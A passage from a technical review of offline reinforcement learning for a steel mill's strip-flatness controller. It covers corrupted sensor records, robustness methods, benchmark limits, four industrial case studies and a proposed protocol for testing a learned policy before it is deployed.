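The theory assumes that the value functions can represent the best policy's true values and the result of any Bellman update. It also assumes that the log covers the best policy and that the learner knows ζ, which determines α and the margins. If the log is also well explored, the guaranteed loss is the ordinary error from limited data plus a term proportional to:

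ζ/(nC)

where n is the number of recorded runs and C measures how well they explore. For linear problems this is about dζ/n, which nearly matches the best that any method could achieve. Because the ordinary error shrinks with √n, corruption adds little as long as ζ grows no faster than √n. As in RIQL's theorem, more data doesn't help if a constant share is badly wrong.

Ye and colleagues trained ten Q-functions and measured uncertainty by how much they disagreed. Adding the weights to MSG, one of the ensemble methods in the third view's benchmark, raised its average return on corrupted robot data from 1,084 to 2,213. They tuned α by experiment instead of calculating it from ζ. They suggest setting α to about 1/√n, but the theory behind this comes from online learning. They list offline learning with an unknown ζ as an open problem.

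### More features than records

These bounds grow with the number of features, so they are useless when a model has more features than records. Tran, Nika and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Offline Reinforcement Learning with Corruption Robustness*, study problems in which only s of the d features matter and the learner doesn't know which. The usual analysis of pessimistic value iteration can fail here even on clean data. To be safe at every state and action, each margin has to allow for the worst possible set of features, which makes the margins far too large.

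Tran and colleagues use an *actor-critic* method, which alternates between two steps. One step finds the lowest total reward for the current policy that is consistent with the data. The other moves the policy towards actions with higher estimated values. Because the method fixes the policy before estimating its value, it needs a pessimistic estimate only of the policy's total reward from the starting state, not of the value of every state and action.

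If only s of the d features matter, the guaranteed loss grows with √(sε) instead of √(dε), where ε is the share of false data. With 10 relevant features out of 1,000, that makes it ten times smaller. But the regression behind this result takes too long to compute for large problems. A faster version replaces √ε with the fourth root of ε, which raises that factor from 0.1 to 0.32 when 1% of the data is false. Even then, no efficient way is known to carry out the pessimistic step, and the step's settings still depend on ε.

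Their ε also counts whole runs, so a single false reading makes a run false. If 0.1% of a mill's transitions were false at random, almost every coil of 6,000 transitions would contain at least one, and ε would be close to 100%.

### What independent sources make possible

A limit on the amount of corruption isn't always enough to guarantee robustness. Everitt and colleagues prove that a learner can do almost as badly as possible even if it knows that only a few states have false rewards. This is because an ordinary learner finds out a state's reward only by being in that state, so no other evidence contradicts a reward that is falsely high.

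They then consider learners that can also get information about a state from elsewhere. If at most q sources are false, the learner can find the true reward of every state that has either a source known to be accurate or more than 2q sources, which allows a majority vote. On a roll with four force sensors per zone, three good sensors can outvote a faulty one, but two faulty ones could produce a tie. If all four share an error, such as one caused by a hot strip centre, the learner needs an outside source, such as a measurement taken when the whole strip is at room temperature.

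Where no independent source exists, Everitt and colleagues suggest choosing at random among the states with high recorded rewards instead of always choosing the state with the highest. If at most 0.1% of states have false rewards, the loss is at most about 6% of the maximum reward. If at most 1% do, the limit rises to 19%. The proof assumes that the learner can stay in any state and that high rewards are common. The cut-off for a "high" reward depends on how many states have false rewards.

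### What checks on a mill can establish

Liu, Cullen and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-level Certified Defense Against Poisoning Attacks in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, report a guarantee that performance drops by no more than 50% when up to 7% of the training data is poisoned, compared with 0.008% in earlier work. To use this guarantee, engineers would have to show that no more than 7% of their logged data is false.

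Calibrations are poor evidence of the share of bad data. If a roll passes its test in January and reads 3 I-units high in June, the fault may have begun at any time in between, so anywhere from almost none to almost all of the records could be false. Calibrations are better evidence of the size of the errors. If the drift went steadily in one direction, no reading was off by more than 3 I-units, which helps to bound ζ. Redundant sensors give only a minimum for the share of bad data, because they don't reveal faults that affect all of them.

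Inspecting randomly chosen coils off the mill can put an upper limit on the share of coils with false records. If 300 coils all match their records, engineers can be 95% confident that the share is below 1%. The sample size is the number of coils, not transitions, because transitions from one coil usually share the same faults. If inspection wrongly rejects the records of 2% of good coils, a true share of 1% will look like about 3%. Cho, Luo and Gao (2025), in *Robust Confidence Intervals for a Binomial Proportion*, calculate how much precision an estimated proportion loses when an unknown share of the observations is false. Engineers also can't inspect coils that the mill has already sold, which probably account for most of an old log.

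A limit on the share of bad data in the whole log may do little to protect individual products. On a mill like Ringwood's, with about 3,000 rolling schedules, an average schedule makes up 0.03% of the log, so a 1% limit would allow every record from 30 such schedules to be false. Checking 300 coils from each schedule would mean inspecting 900,000 coils. Faults at the roll usually affect many schedules, so engineers can learn something about the others by checking one, but a wrong width or flatness target may affect only one schedule.

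Inspected coils are therefore more useful for correcting errors than for counting them. Suppose 30 coils show that the roll reads 3 I-units high on average, with a standard deviation of 2 between coils. The standard error of the offset is then about 0.4 I-units, so subtracting the estimated offset removes most of the error from the log. This correction needs a tenth as many coils as establishing the 1% limit, and the learner no longer has to allow for the offset.

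### When one controller produced all the data

The other condition is coverage, which a log from a single controller usually doesn't meet. With partial coverage, the guarantee holds only relative to policies that the log covers. The loss grows with √κ, where κ is the largest ratio, across state-action pairs, of how often the comparison policy uses a pair to how often the pair appears in the log.

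κ is 1 for the old controller. It is at least 20 for a policy that always makes an adjustment which operators made 5% of the time in the same state, and the guaranteed bound on that policy's loss is about 4.5 times as large. If nobody ever made the adjustment, κ is infinite and there is no guarantee. A log from one controller can therefore be enough to guarantee that the new policy won't be much worse than the old one, but hardly enough to guarantee that it will be close to the best possible.

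Full coverage is even harder to achieve. If the controller always applies −ky, the log has no variation in one direction of the feature space, so ξ is zero and the bound, which has ξ in its denominator, becomes infinite.

Small random test movements would fix this. With k = 1 and readings scaled to a variance of 1, movements with a standard deviation of 0.1 raise ξ to about 0.005, and a standard deviation of 0.3 raises it to about 0.04. The guarantee needs ε to be below ξ, so it could hold with at most 0.5% false records for the smaller movements and 4% for the larger ones. The theorem's limit on the size of the features would lower both figures. If the controller's usual adjustments change the flatness by about 2 I-units, the larger test movements would change it by about 0.6 I-units.

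## Whether the same faults continue once the controller runs

The theorems above, and most of the benchmark tests before them, deal with *training-time corruption*, errors in the records from which a policy learns. Researchers then test the policy on accurate readings, although they also tested the Robust Decision Transformer on noisy ones. On a mill, the roll that produced the records usually stays in service, so the policy may also be subject to *run-time corruption*, errors in the readings it receives while it controls the plant. How engineers should handle bad records depends on whether the run-time readings will also be corrupted.

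### One flatness zone in three cases

Suppose the true flatness error in one zone varies around zero with a standard deviation of 2 I-units, and the sensor adds random noise with a standard deviation of 1 I-unit. Noise then makes up 20% of the variance in the readings. As before, one unit of adjustment changes the flatness by 0.5 I-units, and the example leaves out the travel delay.

When the reading is 5, the true error is probably smaller, because noise has inflated many of the large readings. If both quantities are normally distributed, the best estimate is a shrunken reading:

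best estimate = 2² / (2² + 1²) × 5 = 0.8 × 5 = 4

This is the Kalman filter's calculation with a prediction of zero. The best adjustment is therefore −8 units, not −10.

If the noise stays the same, a learner can find this response from the uncleaned records. Among records with a reading of 5, the true error averages 4, so adjustments near −8 earn the highest average reward. This works only if the log contains some variation in the adjustments that doesn't depend on the noise. Cleaning the recorded states but leaving the live readings noisy would make the policy worse, because it would learn to correct for the full reading, including the noise.

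Repairing the sensor makes the readings accurate, but the policy still scales them down, so it removes only 4 I-units of a 5 I-unit error and leaves the remaining 1 I-unit for the next correction.

In the third case, the records are accurate and a fault appears later. The policy has learned to act on its readings as if they were exact, so if noise with a standard deviation of 3 I-units appears in them, the policy makes the strip less flat than it would be with no control.

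The table gives the typical error left after one correction, in I-units. Without any correction it would be 2.

| Readings in operation | Policy from noisy records | Policy from accurate records | Best response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same noise as in the noisy records | 0.89 | 1.00 | 0.89 |
| Accurate | 0.40 | 0 | 0 |
| Noise three times as large | 2.43 | 3.00 | 1.66 |

The repair still reduces the error under the noisy-record policy from 0.89 to 0.40. Under-correction reduces the repair's benefit but does no new harm.

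The best response to a noisy reading can change even when the noise stays the same. If the new policy halves the standard deviation of the true flatness, noise makes up 50% of the variance in the readings, and the best estimate of the true flatness falls from four-fifths of the reading to half.

Storage errors always belong to the second case, because the live readings never contain them.

A sensor offset needs different treatment from random noise, even if it will continue once the controller runs, because it changes which strip earns the highest recorded reward. Engineers should correct the recorded rewards and states for the offset and subtract it from live readings until someone recalibrates the roll.

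Medical statisticians have studied the same mismatch in models that predict patients' outcomes. Luijken, Groenwold and colleagues (2019), in *Impact of predictor measurement heterogeneity across settings*, warn that a model can perform worse on new patients if clinics take the measurements differently, for instance with another manufacturer's test. *Quantitative prediction error analysis to investigate predictive performance under predictor measurement heterogeneity* simulated measurements that varied more in clinical use than in the data used to validate the model, and found that the extra variation could substantially affect the predictions. It recommends estimating the effect of expected differences before using the model. Mill engineers could do this in a simulator by adding plausible faults to the policy's readings.

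### A test of training with noise

In an experiment on air flow, training with noise did not make policies better at handling noise later, although the one-zone example suggests that it would. Paris, Beneddine and Dandois (2020), in *Robust flow control and optimal sensor placement using deep reinforcement learning*, trained a controller to reduce the drag on a cylinder in a simulated flow. The controller received readings from 12 pressure sensors in the wake and adjusted two small jets on the cylinder. The researchers trained batches of 20 policies at several noise levels and tested them at levels from zero to very high. Only the readings were noisy, because the simulator computed the reward from the true drag.

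Policies trained without noise were slightly more robust overall than those trained with it. One policy trained without noise reduced drag by 18.4% when its readings were accurate. It still reduced drag by 17.8% when the noise was more than five times as large as the variation in the pressure signal, and by 12% to 13% when the noise was ten times larger again.

Paris and colleagues suggest that feedback lets the controller correct a bad action at the next step, and that this works better when the errors are independent from one measurement to the next. In the one-zone example, training with noise lowers the error only from 1.00 to 0.89. Noise also makes learning harder, which could cancel a gain of that size.

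The result is encouraging for random noise at the flatness roll. It gives little evidence about a hot strip centre or a misjudged strip edge, because these shift the readings in the same direction for many control cycles, and feedback then repeats the mistake.

### Smoothing the policy around recorded states

Many methods for run-time corruption limit how much the policy's action changes when its reading changes slightly. They build on the *state-adversarial Markov decision process*, a model that Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020) set out in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations*. In each true state, an imaginary adversary replaces the reading with a false one from a permitted set, such as all readings within 1 I-unit of the truth. The policy acts on the false reading while the plant continues from its true state, as also happens when a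 flatness roll is faulty.

The older model of imperfect readings, the *partially observable Markov decision process*, gives each possible reading a fixed probability in each state. The adversary instead picks the reading that most harms the particular policy, so no fixed probabilities can describe its choices.

This makes the problem harder in two ways. First, in a three-state example, the adversary makes one state look like another, so the normally best policy earns nothing, while a random policy still earns some reward. Second, there may be no policy based only on the current reading that is best in every state, because improving the result in one state can worsen it in another.

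However, the possible loss is small if the policy reacts little to false readings:

largest loss in value ≤ 2R × [1 + γ/(1 − γ)²] × D

R is the largest possible size of a reward. D is the largest difference between the policy's action probabilities at a true state and at a permitted false one. With γ = 0.99 and R = 1, D is multiplied by about 19,800, so this limit is about as loose as the one for IQL and is informative only if D is below about 1%. It is more useful for guiding training, where the program can penalise large values of D.

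Zhang and colleagues (2020) tested this penalty on simulated robots that learned by trial and error. These are the total rewards on the hopping robot:

| Training | Accurate readings | Random errors | Most harmful errors found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary (PPO) | 3,168 | 2,915 | 734 |
| With the penalty | 3,704 | 3,709 | 1,224 |
| Harmful errors in half of the training | 174 | 141 | 42 |

Random errors reduced the ordinary policy's reward by 8%, and errors chosen to do harm, with the same maximum size, reduced it by 77%. A lasting sensor fault probably falls somewhere in between, since it isn't chosen to exploit the policy's weaknesses but its errors don't average out either. The last row shows that simply exposing a learner to bad readings can ruin it. *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary* (2021) proposes a more careful version that trains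 the policy and the adversary alternately.

Yang, Bai and colleagues (2022) adapted smoothing to offline learning in *RORL*. Here smoothing brings an extra danger. A disturbed state may be one that the records don't contain, and smoothing gives it nearly the same value as its recorded neighbour. If that neighbour is close to a strip break, the value will be much too high. For each record, RORL therefore does the following:

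1. It generates false states within a small distance of the recorded one.
2. It penalises each Q-function for changing between the recorded state and the worst of the false ones, with a heavier penalty if the value rises than if it falls.
3. It lowers the values of the policy's actions in the false states by an amount that grows with the disagreement among ten Q-functions.
4. It penalises the policy for changing its action much between the recorded state and the worst false state.

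The researchers trained on accurate records of three simulated robots and then disturbed the readings during operation. RORL withstood harmful errors better than two other ensemble methods, while random errors did little damage to any of the three. Removing one part of the method at a time on the walking robot showed that the lowered values in step 3 mattered most. Smoothing the policy mattered mainly for large errors, and smoothing the Q-functions mattered least.

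With accurate readings, RORL averaged 85.7 across 15 data sets, compared with 82.9 for EDAC. The researchers used very light smoothing for that comparison, but allowed disturbances up to seven times larger when training for the tests with harmful errors. The average therefore doesn't measure how well the policies that withstood those errors perform with accurate readings. Training RORL also took about 65% longer than training EDAC.

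For the zone in the earlier example, smoothing would have much the same effect as shrinking the readings. A policy that applies −2 units per I-unit changes its action by 4 units when the reading is wrong by 2 I-units. A smoothness penalty would reduce that response, but the size of the reduction would depend on the chosen settings rather than the sensor's actual noise.

Smoothing weakens the policy's response to each reading, which delays the error caused by an offset but does not prevent it. Suppose the strip is flat and the roll starts to read 3 I-units high. A policy that removes 80% of each reading leaves the strip 2.4 I-units too short after one correction and 2.88 after two, and the error approaches 3 as corrections continue.

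### Inferring the true state from past readings

A policy that uses past readings can do better than one that uses only the latest. If the flatness stays constant for four readings, their average has half the noise of a single reading. In the one-zone example, the best response to that average leaves a typical error of 0.49 I-units instead of 0.89. But four readings span 2 m of strip at 10 m/s, so a policy that uses their average responds later to a sudden change.

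Averaging can't remove a constant offset. Ada, Martius and colleagues (2025) address this problem in *Forecasting in Offline Reinforcement Learning for Non-stationary Environments*. They trained policies on accurate records, then added an unknown offset to the readings in each test run. The offset stayed constant within a run but differed between runs, following patterns from real-world data. This closely resembles a mill whose measuring roll develops a fault after the controller is trained.

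Their method, FORL, uses the change between two readings because a constant offset cancels out of it. In a maze, for example, a robot that moves north for three steps and then hits a wall must have started three steps south of a wall, whatever its position sensor reads. A diffusion model trained on the accurate records generates possible true positions that fit the recent actions and changes. A separate forecasting model predicts the present offset from earlier ones. For each part of the state, FORL picks the forecast closest to one of the possible positions.

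The table gives average scores in a large maze:

| Policy | Alone | With forecast only | With FORL |
|---|---|---|---|
| TD3-BC | 3.0 | 8.9 | 34.4 |
| RORL | 2.8 | 21.6 | 71.9 |

RORL's smoothing alone did not help against these offsets, but RORL gave the best result once FORL had estimated the true position. Across the maze tasks, the other methods' scores dropped suddenly even when the offsets were a quarter of their full size, while FORL's declined gradually.

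The full method occasionally needs the true offsets of earlier runs, which calibrations could provide on a mill. Without any past offsets, the diffusion model alone still raised scores by about 150% over the uncorrected policy, but it would probably be much less useful on a mill. A maze has walls, so the same movement has different results in different places, and those differences help reveal the offset. In the simple flatness model used here, an adjustment of one unit changes the flatness by 0.5 I-units whether the strip is flat or 3 I-units off, so the changes in the readings contain no information about the offset.

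FORL is part of a shift since 2025 towards estimating the true state instead of only making the policy less sensitive to corrupted readings. *Learning Causal States Under Partial Observability and Perturbation* (Li, Shan and colleagues, 2025) uses a diffusion model to remove disturbances from readings that are also incomplete. It proves a limit on the resulting error in the learned values, and its method can be used with any reinforcement-learning algorithm.

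Other recent work keeps the older assumption that each false reading stays within a fixed distance of the true one. *Off-Policy Actor-Critic for Adversarial Observation Robustness* (2025) makes this assumption and notes that most related research does too. *Certifying Lower Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial State Perturbations* (2026) seeks a guaranteed minimum performance under disturbed readings. To use such a guarantee, engineers would need to know the largest possible reading error. They might be able to estimate it for edge effects, but a dead sensor's false reading of 53 I-units would exceed any useful limit.

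### Thin stability margins and slower correction

A policy that handles noisy readings well can still fail if the mill responds slightly differently from the one it learned on. Engineers measure this risk by the *gain margin*, how much the plant's response can strengthen or weaken before the control loop becomes unstable, and the *phase margin*, how much extra lag the loop can tolerate.

Venkataraman and Seiler (2018), in *Recovering Robustness in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, show how small these margins can be. They took a standard example from control theory, an unstable plant with one noisy measurement, and searched for a good controller from 30,000 random starting points, repeatedly adjusting four numbers to raise the expected reward. The best controller came within 8.3% of the theoretical optimum, but the loop became unstable if the plant's response strengthened by 1.1% or weakened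 by 3.7%. Its phase margin was a third of a degree. The optimal controller was even more fragile, tolerating a strengthening of only 0.07%.

The search used exact calculations instead of sampled data, so a shortage of data can't explain the result. The reward didn't depend on how well the controller tolerated a different plant. The problem should be less extreme in a flatness loop, because the process is stable without control. But Venkataraman and Seiler note that margins can also be poor for stable plants, and the parameters on Ringwood's mill vary by far more than a few per cent.

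More random disturbance of the plant during training made the margins smaller, but varying the effect of the controller's actions helped. In each training run, the researchers multiplied those actions by a random factor, up to 40% above or below normal. Larger variations gave wider margins but a higher cost. A mill could do this in a simulator but not with a fixed log, because the recorded actions have already had their effect.

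A simple flatness controller with no predictor might correct a fixed share of the measured error in every cycle. Because of the travel delay, its latest reading is four cycles old, and the loop becomes unstable if the share exceeds about 35%. A controller that corrects 30% can tolerate actuators only 16% stronger than expected, while one that corrects 20% can tolerate 74%. The 20% controller is safer but takes longer to correct a sudden disturbance.

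Training for a very noisy sensor has a similar drawback. With noise of 3 I-units, the best policy in the one-zone example corrects about 30% of each measured error. If the sensor is repaired, that policy needs five corrections to bring an error of 5 I-units below 1, while a policy that corrected the full measured error would need only one. If each correction waits 0.2 seconds for the result of the last, the four extra corrections take 0.8 seconds, during which 8 m of strip passes.

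On the robot benchmarks, smoothing sometimes raised the reward even with accurate readings, as it did on the hopping robot, probably because the ordinary policies were far from optimal. A well-tuned flatness controller has less room to improve, so a mill should expect smoothing to make the controller more robust but slower to correct flatness.

Engineers could partly avoid this drawback by giving the policy the sensor's current noise level as an extra input and training it with several levels of added noise. They can estimate the level from rapidly changing differences among the four sensors in a zone, and update it after a repair. The policy could then respond more cautiously when the roll's readings are noisier. This estimate would miss an offset shared by all four sensors, and a zone with no working sensor would still need a fallback controller that doesn't use the roll.

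## Whether benchmark results carry over to a working plant

The third view's scores come from a benchmark that ranks learning methods by how well they cope with errors researchers added to accurate robot data. A mill could use those scores to choose a method, but only if its errors, records and ways of judging a policy are similar enough to the benchmark's. Evidence from working plants is scarce. *Artificial Intelligence for Energy Optimization in Data Centers* (2026), a survey of one of the most active fields, concludes that "deployment evidence has not kept pace with algorithmic sophistication".

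### Scattered errors and lasting faults

Yang, Zhong and colleagues corrupted a random 30% of the transitions, so most false records had accurate ones beside them. At that rate, a run of false records lasts 1.4 records on average, and the chance that ten records in a row are false is about six in a million. But a fault at a flatness roll can last for a whole coil, or 6,000 records.

Methods that use neighbouring records handle scattered errors more easily than lasting faults. The Decision Transformer takes in 20 steps at a time, and in the benchmark about six of them would contain a false state. During a lasting fault all 20 do, and nothing else in the sequence reveals the error.

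Scattered errors also tend to average out. *Comparison of Model Predictive and Reinforcement Learning Methods for Fault Tolerant Control* (2020) notes that learned values depend on many measurements, and that with Gaussian sensor noise the average converges to the true value. The benchmark's false rewards are mild for a similar reason, since they average zero. If they replace 30% of the rewards, the average recorded reward for every action is 0.7 times the true one, so with enough data the best policy stays the same. By contrast, a fault that hides a buckle always raises the reward, and only for the settings in use at the time.

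Experiments with sensor faults during operation suggest that the length of a fault matters. *Learning-based Framework for Sensor Fault-Tolerant Building HVAC Control with Model-assisted Learning* (2021) tested a heating and cooling controller with faults of different lengths. An ordinary learned controller violated the temperature limits 0.08% of the time without faults, 1.18% with faults of one control step and 4.17% with faults of five steps. With five-step faults, a fault-tolerant version violated them 1.87% of the time. Longer faults probably also meant more false readings in total, so duration alone may not explain the rise.

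*Towards Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning for Traffic Signal Control* (2019) made traffic sensors fail in bursts by switching each one at random between a working and a failed state. Controllers trained without failures became very unreliable. The air-flow policies of Paris and colleagues coped well with noise without such training, but that noise was independent from one reading to the next, as in the benchmark.

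### False values that agree with each other

Most of the benchmark's tests alter only one element of a transition. For the mixed tests, Yang, Wang and colleagues made four passes through the data, each time altering one element in a new random set of transitions. With 30% picked in each pass, the state, reward and next state are all false in only 0.3³, or 2.7%, of transitions, and the three errors are unrelated. Xu and colleagues also altered states, actions and rewards independently. In contrast, a dead sensor in a flatness roll makes the state, reward and next state false in every transition while the fault lasts, and the false values agree with one another.

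A dead sensor is much harder to find than noise added to only one copy of a state. In a log stored in time order, the next state in one record should equal the state in the following record. If a benchmark stores these two copies separately and adds noise to only one, a program could find the altered records by comparing them. This comparison would not reveal a dead sensor, because both copies contain the same false profile.

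The benchmark also adds its errors to the data after the robot has acted, so none of the recorded actions was a response to a false reading. Its noisy states are therefore a reasonable model of storage errors but a poor model of errors at the roll, because the old controller acted on those.

### Records from one cautious controller

Most of the third view's scores come from data recorded while a program was still learning, so the data contain a wide range of good and bad actions. *A Benchmark Environment Motivated by Industrial Control Problems* (2017) describes a more realistic industrial log, produced by a safe but mediocre controller. Because that controller explores little, the log contains plenty of data about some conditions and very little about others.

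*Comparing Model-free and Model-based Algorithms for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Swazinna, Udluft and colleagues, 2022) used this environment to test offline methods under complicated plant noise, which the usual robot tasks lack. Hybrid methods, which use a learned model of the plant to generate extra training data for a Q-function, had severe difficulties, and simpler methods did best. The comparison didn't involve faulty sensors, so it suggests that rankings from robot data may not hold in industry even when the records are accurate.

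In such a narrow log, a few coils with faulty readings can also make up much of the data on a rarely used setting, even if the log as a whole is accurate.

### Four industrial studies

Four studies have applied offline learning to industrial processes. Yuan, Zhang and colleagues controlled a paste thickener, a tank in which solids settle out of a slurry, at a copper mine (*Controlling Partially Observed Industrial System Based on Offline Reinforcement Learning*, 2025). Zhan, Zhu and colleagues controlled the air-cooling units in two server rooms of a commercial data centre in China (*Data Center Cooling System Optimization Using Offline Reinforcement Learning*, 2025). Zhan, Xu and colleagues recommended settings for burning coal in power stations (*DeepThermal*, 2022). Nievas and colleagues ran their press-hardening study in a simulator, using models that had earlier matched measurements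 at a pilot plant.

| Process | Training records | Test | Reported result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paste thickener | From a conventional controller designed to collect them | Simulator and real thickener | Error in the concentration of the outflow fell by over 12% |
| Data-centre cooling | 15 and 20 months of logs, about 140,000 and 180,000 records | Over 2,000 hours of operation | 14% to 21% less cooling energy per unit of server energy, with no temperature violations |
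| Power-station combustion | 1 to 2 years of logs, typically 1 to 2 million records | Trials of 1 to 1.5 hours, with operators carrying out the advice | Efficiency rose by at most 0.31 to 0.52 percentage points |
| Press hardening | Five simulated data sets of 20,000 records | 50 simulated batches of 50 parts | Production time 3% to 10% shorter than with fixed timings, with no defective parts |

The data-centre study is the strongest evidence. Its logs came from conventional controllers, so they covered a narrow range of actions, as a mill's logs would. The operators first let the policy control four cooling units in each room, then six, then all 10 or 11. In one comparison, the policy ran four units for 14 days and the old controller ran them for the next 14. The policy used less cooling energy at every level of server load. The largest savings are less certain because they were calculated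 by comparing runs in autumn with days in May, but cooling energy also fell when the policy took over from the old controller in autumn.

*Digital Twin-Based Cooling System Optimization for Data Center* (2026) notes that an earlier claim of a 40% cut in Google's cooling energy drew criticism for lacking peer review and reproducibility. The newer study appeared at a peer-reviewed conference and gives energy figures for each test period. On a test rig with 22 servers, Zhan and colleagues also tried CQL, one of the methods in the third view's benchmark. CQL used little energy but let the air exceed the temperature limit. They argue that simulated benchmarks often have unrealistic data and tasks and give misleading results.

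The power-station trials are weaker evidence because the reported gain is the largest increase in combustion efficiency over its starting value during about an hour. The highest of many fluctuating readings will usually be above the first even if nothing has improved. However, three related measurements, including the carbon left in the ash, fell, which makes a real gain more likely. DeepThermal is a hybrid method, the type that did badly in the comparison by Swazinna, Udluft and colleagues, so the evidence about which methods suit industry is mixed.

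In press hardening, as mentioned earlier, success depended on the variety of the recorded actions. Nievas and colleagues trained one policy on each data set, with these results:

| Random actions in the records | Reduction in production time |
|---|---|
| 0% | 9.6% |
| 20% | 9.75% |
| 40% | 10.0% |
| 60% | 9.3% |
| 80% | 3.0% |

The controller that produced the data achieved 9.2% without random actions, but two of its 2,500 parts were defective. The differences between the first three policies are small enough to be due to chance. The last result is clearly worse, which the researchers attribute to excessive exploration. They also considered records from fixed timings unsuitable for training, because such records contain no exploration.

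A mill couldn't set its roll bending at random in 40% of control cycles, so small test movements are a more realistic way to add variety. The data set without random actions probably worked because the controller adjusted its timings to the sheet and die temperatures, which varied from part to part.

### How the studies handled measurement errors

None of the three full papers reports a test with deliberately corrupted records, and the abstract of the thickener study doesn't mention one.

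Yuan and colleagues list heavy noise and incomplete observation among the main difficulties of controlling a thickener, and they designed their algorithm for a plant whose sensors measure only part of its state. That design may help with random noise, but it doesn't show what a lasting offset would do. If the reported 12% improvement was measured with the plant's own concentration meter, an offset in that meter wouldn't show up in the result, and the policy could have held the wrong concentration more steadily.

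In the data centre, the control system removed "problematic" samples from the live data and converted the rest to regular five-minute intervals. It then averaged each action with the previous four, which limits the effect of a single bad reading. The researchers also scaled the readings by fixed ranges, such as 1 to 40 °C for temperatures. A dead sensor can't distort these ranges, as it could if they were calculated from the data.

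The data-centre result has another advantage over a flatness score: its main measure, energy use, doesn't come from the temperature sensors. But if every sensor read 1 °C too low, the policy would cool less and save energy, and the log would show no violation even if the air was actually slightly too warm.

DeepThermal combines readings from sensors that monitor similar conditions. If it averages four sensors and one reads 4 °C too high, the result is only 1 °C too high, but the average hides the disagreement that would have revealed the fault. Zhan, Xu and colleagues also added random noise while training their model of the boiler, and they discarded simulated records where a small change in the input caused a large change in the prediction. These steps address errors in the model, but a model trained on consistently false readings could still pass this sensitivity check.

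Nievas and colleagues had no measurement errors to handle, because their simulator supplied the temperatures directly. Their tests varied the temperature of the sheets but not the accuracy of the readings.

The plant studies show that offline learning can work with ordinary industrial records, which probably contained some errors. But nobody measured how many, and companies are less likely to publish failed trials than successful ones. The data-centre policy acted once every five minutes, 6,000 times less often than a flatness controller with a 50-millisecond cycle, so operators had far more time to notice a mistake.

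A search of preprints found no flatness study that provides even this indirect evidence by injecting sensor faults into its training data. The closest results concerned heating and cooling in buildings. A steel-industry journal may have published such a study, but for now the effect of these faults on a learned flatness controller must largely be inferred from other fields.

### Scoring a policy on corrupted records

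Before a live trial, mill engineers without an accurate simulator have to estimate a policy's performance from the log. They can learn a Q-function for the new policy or average the recorded rewards, giving more weight to actions the new policy would choose more often. Either way, errors in the recorded rewards carry over to the estimate.

In the earlier example, a roll reads 3 I-units too high and the reward is minus the square of the reading. Policy A brings the reading to zero, while Policy B allows for the offset and makes the strip flat.

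| | Reading | Reward according to the log | True flatness | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy A | 0 | 0 | −3 | −9 |
| Policy B | 3 | −9 | 0 | 0 |

With a discount factor of 0.99, Policy A's value calculated from the log is 900 higher than Policy B's, but its true value is 900 lower.

Keeping part of the log for testing doesn't solve this, because both parts contain the offset. It can help if a fault affected only some coils, provided engineers split the log by coil. If they split it by transition, records from the same faulty coil end up in both parts, and their matching errors can make the faulty readings look correct.

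A corrupted log can also make a robust method look worse than an ordinary one. Suppose high coolant flow leaves an average flatness error of 3 I-units and low flow leaves 2.5. On a quarter of the high-flow coils, the software fills in a dead channel, which hides a defect and lowers the recorded error to 0.5. The recorded average for high flow then falls to about 2.4. A robust learner that ignored those coils would correctly choose low flow, but an evaluation based on the log would rank its policy below one that chose high flow.

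Swazinna, Udluft and Runkler (2021), in *Overcoming Model Bias for Robust Offline Deep Reinforcement Learning*, write that without access to the plant there is "no reliable way to perform policy selection". To address this, they keep the policy close to the recorded data, but this approach has the same weakness as the first view when the readings are false.

The data-centre researchers chose their policies through offline evaluation and *open-loop inspection*, which means checking the actions a policy would choose without carrying them out. Inspection can reveal absurd actions, but it probably wouldn't reveal the problem with Policy A, because the old controller also tried to bring the reading to zero. A live trial wouldn't reveal it either if the score came from the same roll.

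### A test for a flatness policy

A mill could test a learning method in a simulator before giving a policy any control. Engineers would add faults to the simulated roll's readings and run the old controller on them, so that it reacts to the faults as it would on the mill. The faults should include a dead zone that software fills in from neighbouring zones, a channel that drifts 5% low, an offset at one edge, and a hot strip centre whose effect grows with rolling speed.

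The two-state process from the traffic study could determine when faults start and stop. Suppose a fault lasts for one coil on average and faults affect 1% of the records. In any given cycle, a fault then has a 1 in 6,000 chance of ending, and a new one has about a 1 in 594,000 chance of starting, which means a new fault starts roughly once in eight hours of rolling.

The engineers would also make a second log with the same number of errors, of similar size, but added at random after the run, as in the benchmark. They would train each candidate method on both logs and score the policies by the true flatness of the simulated strip. If a method did well when trained on the scattered errors but worse than the old controller when trained on the lasting faults, its benchmark score would be a poor reason to choose it.

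The best policy would then receive the mill's live readings and record the adjustments it would make, while the old controller continued to run the mill. Engineers could safely blank out a zone in the policy's input during normal production. They could also give it the archived copy of the same readings. If its adjustments differed from those based on the live readings, archiving would have altered the data enough to affect control.

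To score the policy, the mill would inspect coils with an instrument other than the flatness roll, once the strip had cooled, and allow for the effect of coiling. For each inspected section, they could estimate the flatness that the policy would have produced:

estimated flatness = inspected flatness + g × (policy's adjustment − old controller's adjustment)

The engineers would measure the actuator strength g with small test movements. Suppose the roll read zero and neither controller called for an adjustment, but inspection shows that the edge was 3 I-units too short. The policy's error is then 3 I-units. With g = 0.5, a policy that called for +6 units would have an error of zero.

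This calculation covers one adjustment at a time, so it can't show what happens when the policy's own actions affect the next readings. A good score would therefore justify only a limited trial, with control handed over in stages, as at the data centre and the Fadhili gas plant. The trial should also cover only the rolling schedules that the engineers had inspected.

The mill should decide in advance which result would stop the policy's introduction. A reasonable rule is to stop unless the inspected coils show, with 95% confidence, that the policy's average flatness error exceeds the old controller's by no more than 0.5 I-units. If the difference between the controllers has a standard deviation of 2 I-units from coil to coil, inspecting 60 coils would measure the average difference to within about 0.5 I-units. A policy that was really 0.5 I-units worse would then pass about 2.5% of the time,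 and one that was 0.5 I-units better would pass about 97% of the time. A policy as good as the old controller would fail about half the time, but a mill has little reason to introduce a controller that is no better.

Sensor faults need a separate rule, because 60 ordinary coils might not include one. For each injected fault, engineers could give the same false readings to the policy and a copy of the old controller. If the policy's adjustments would leave the real strip less flat than the old controller's, the mill should not introduce the policy, even if it did better on every inspected coil.
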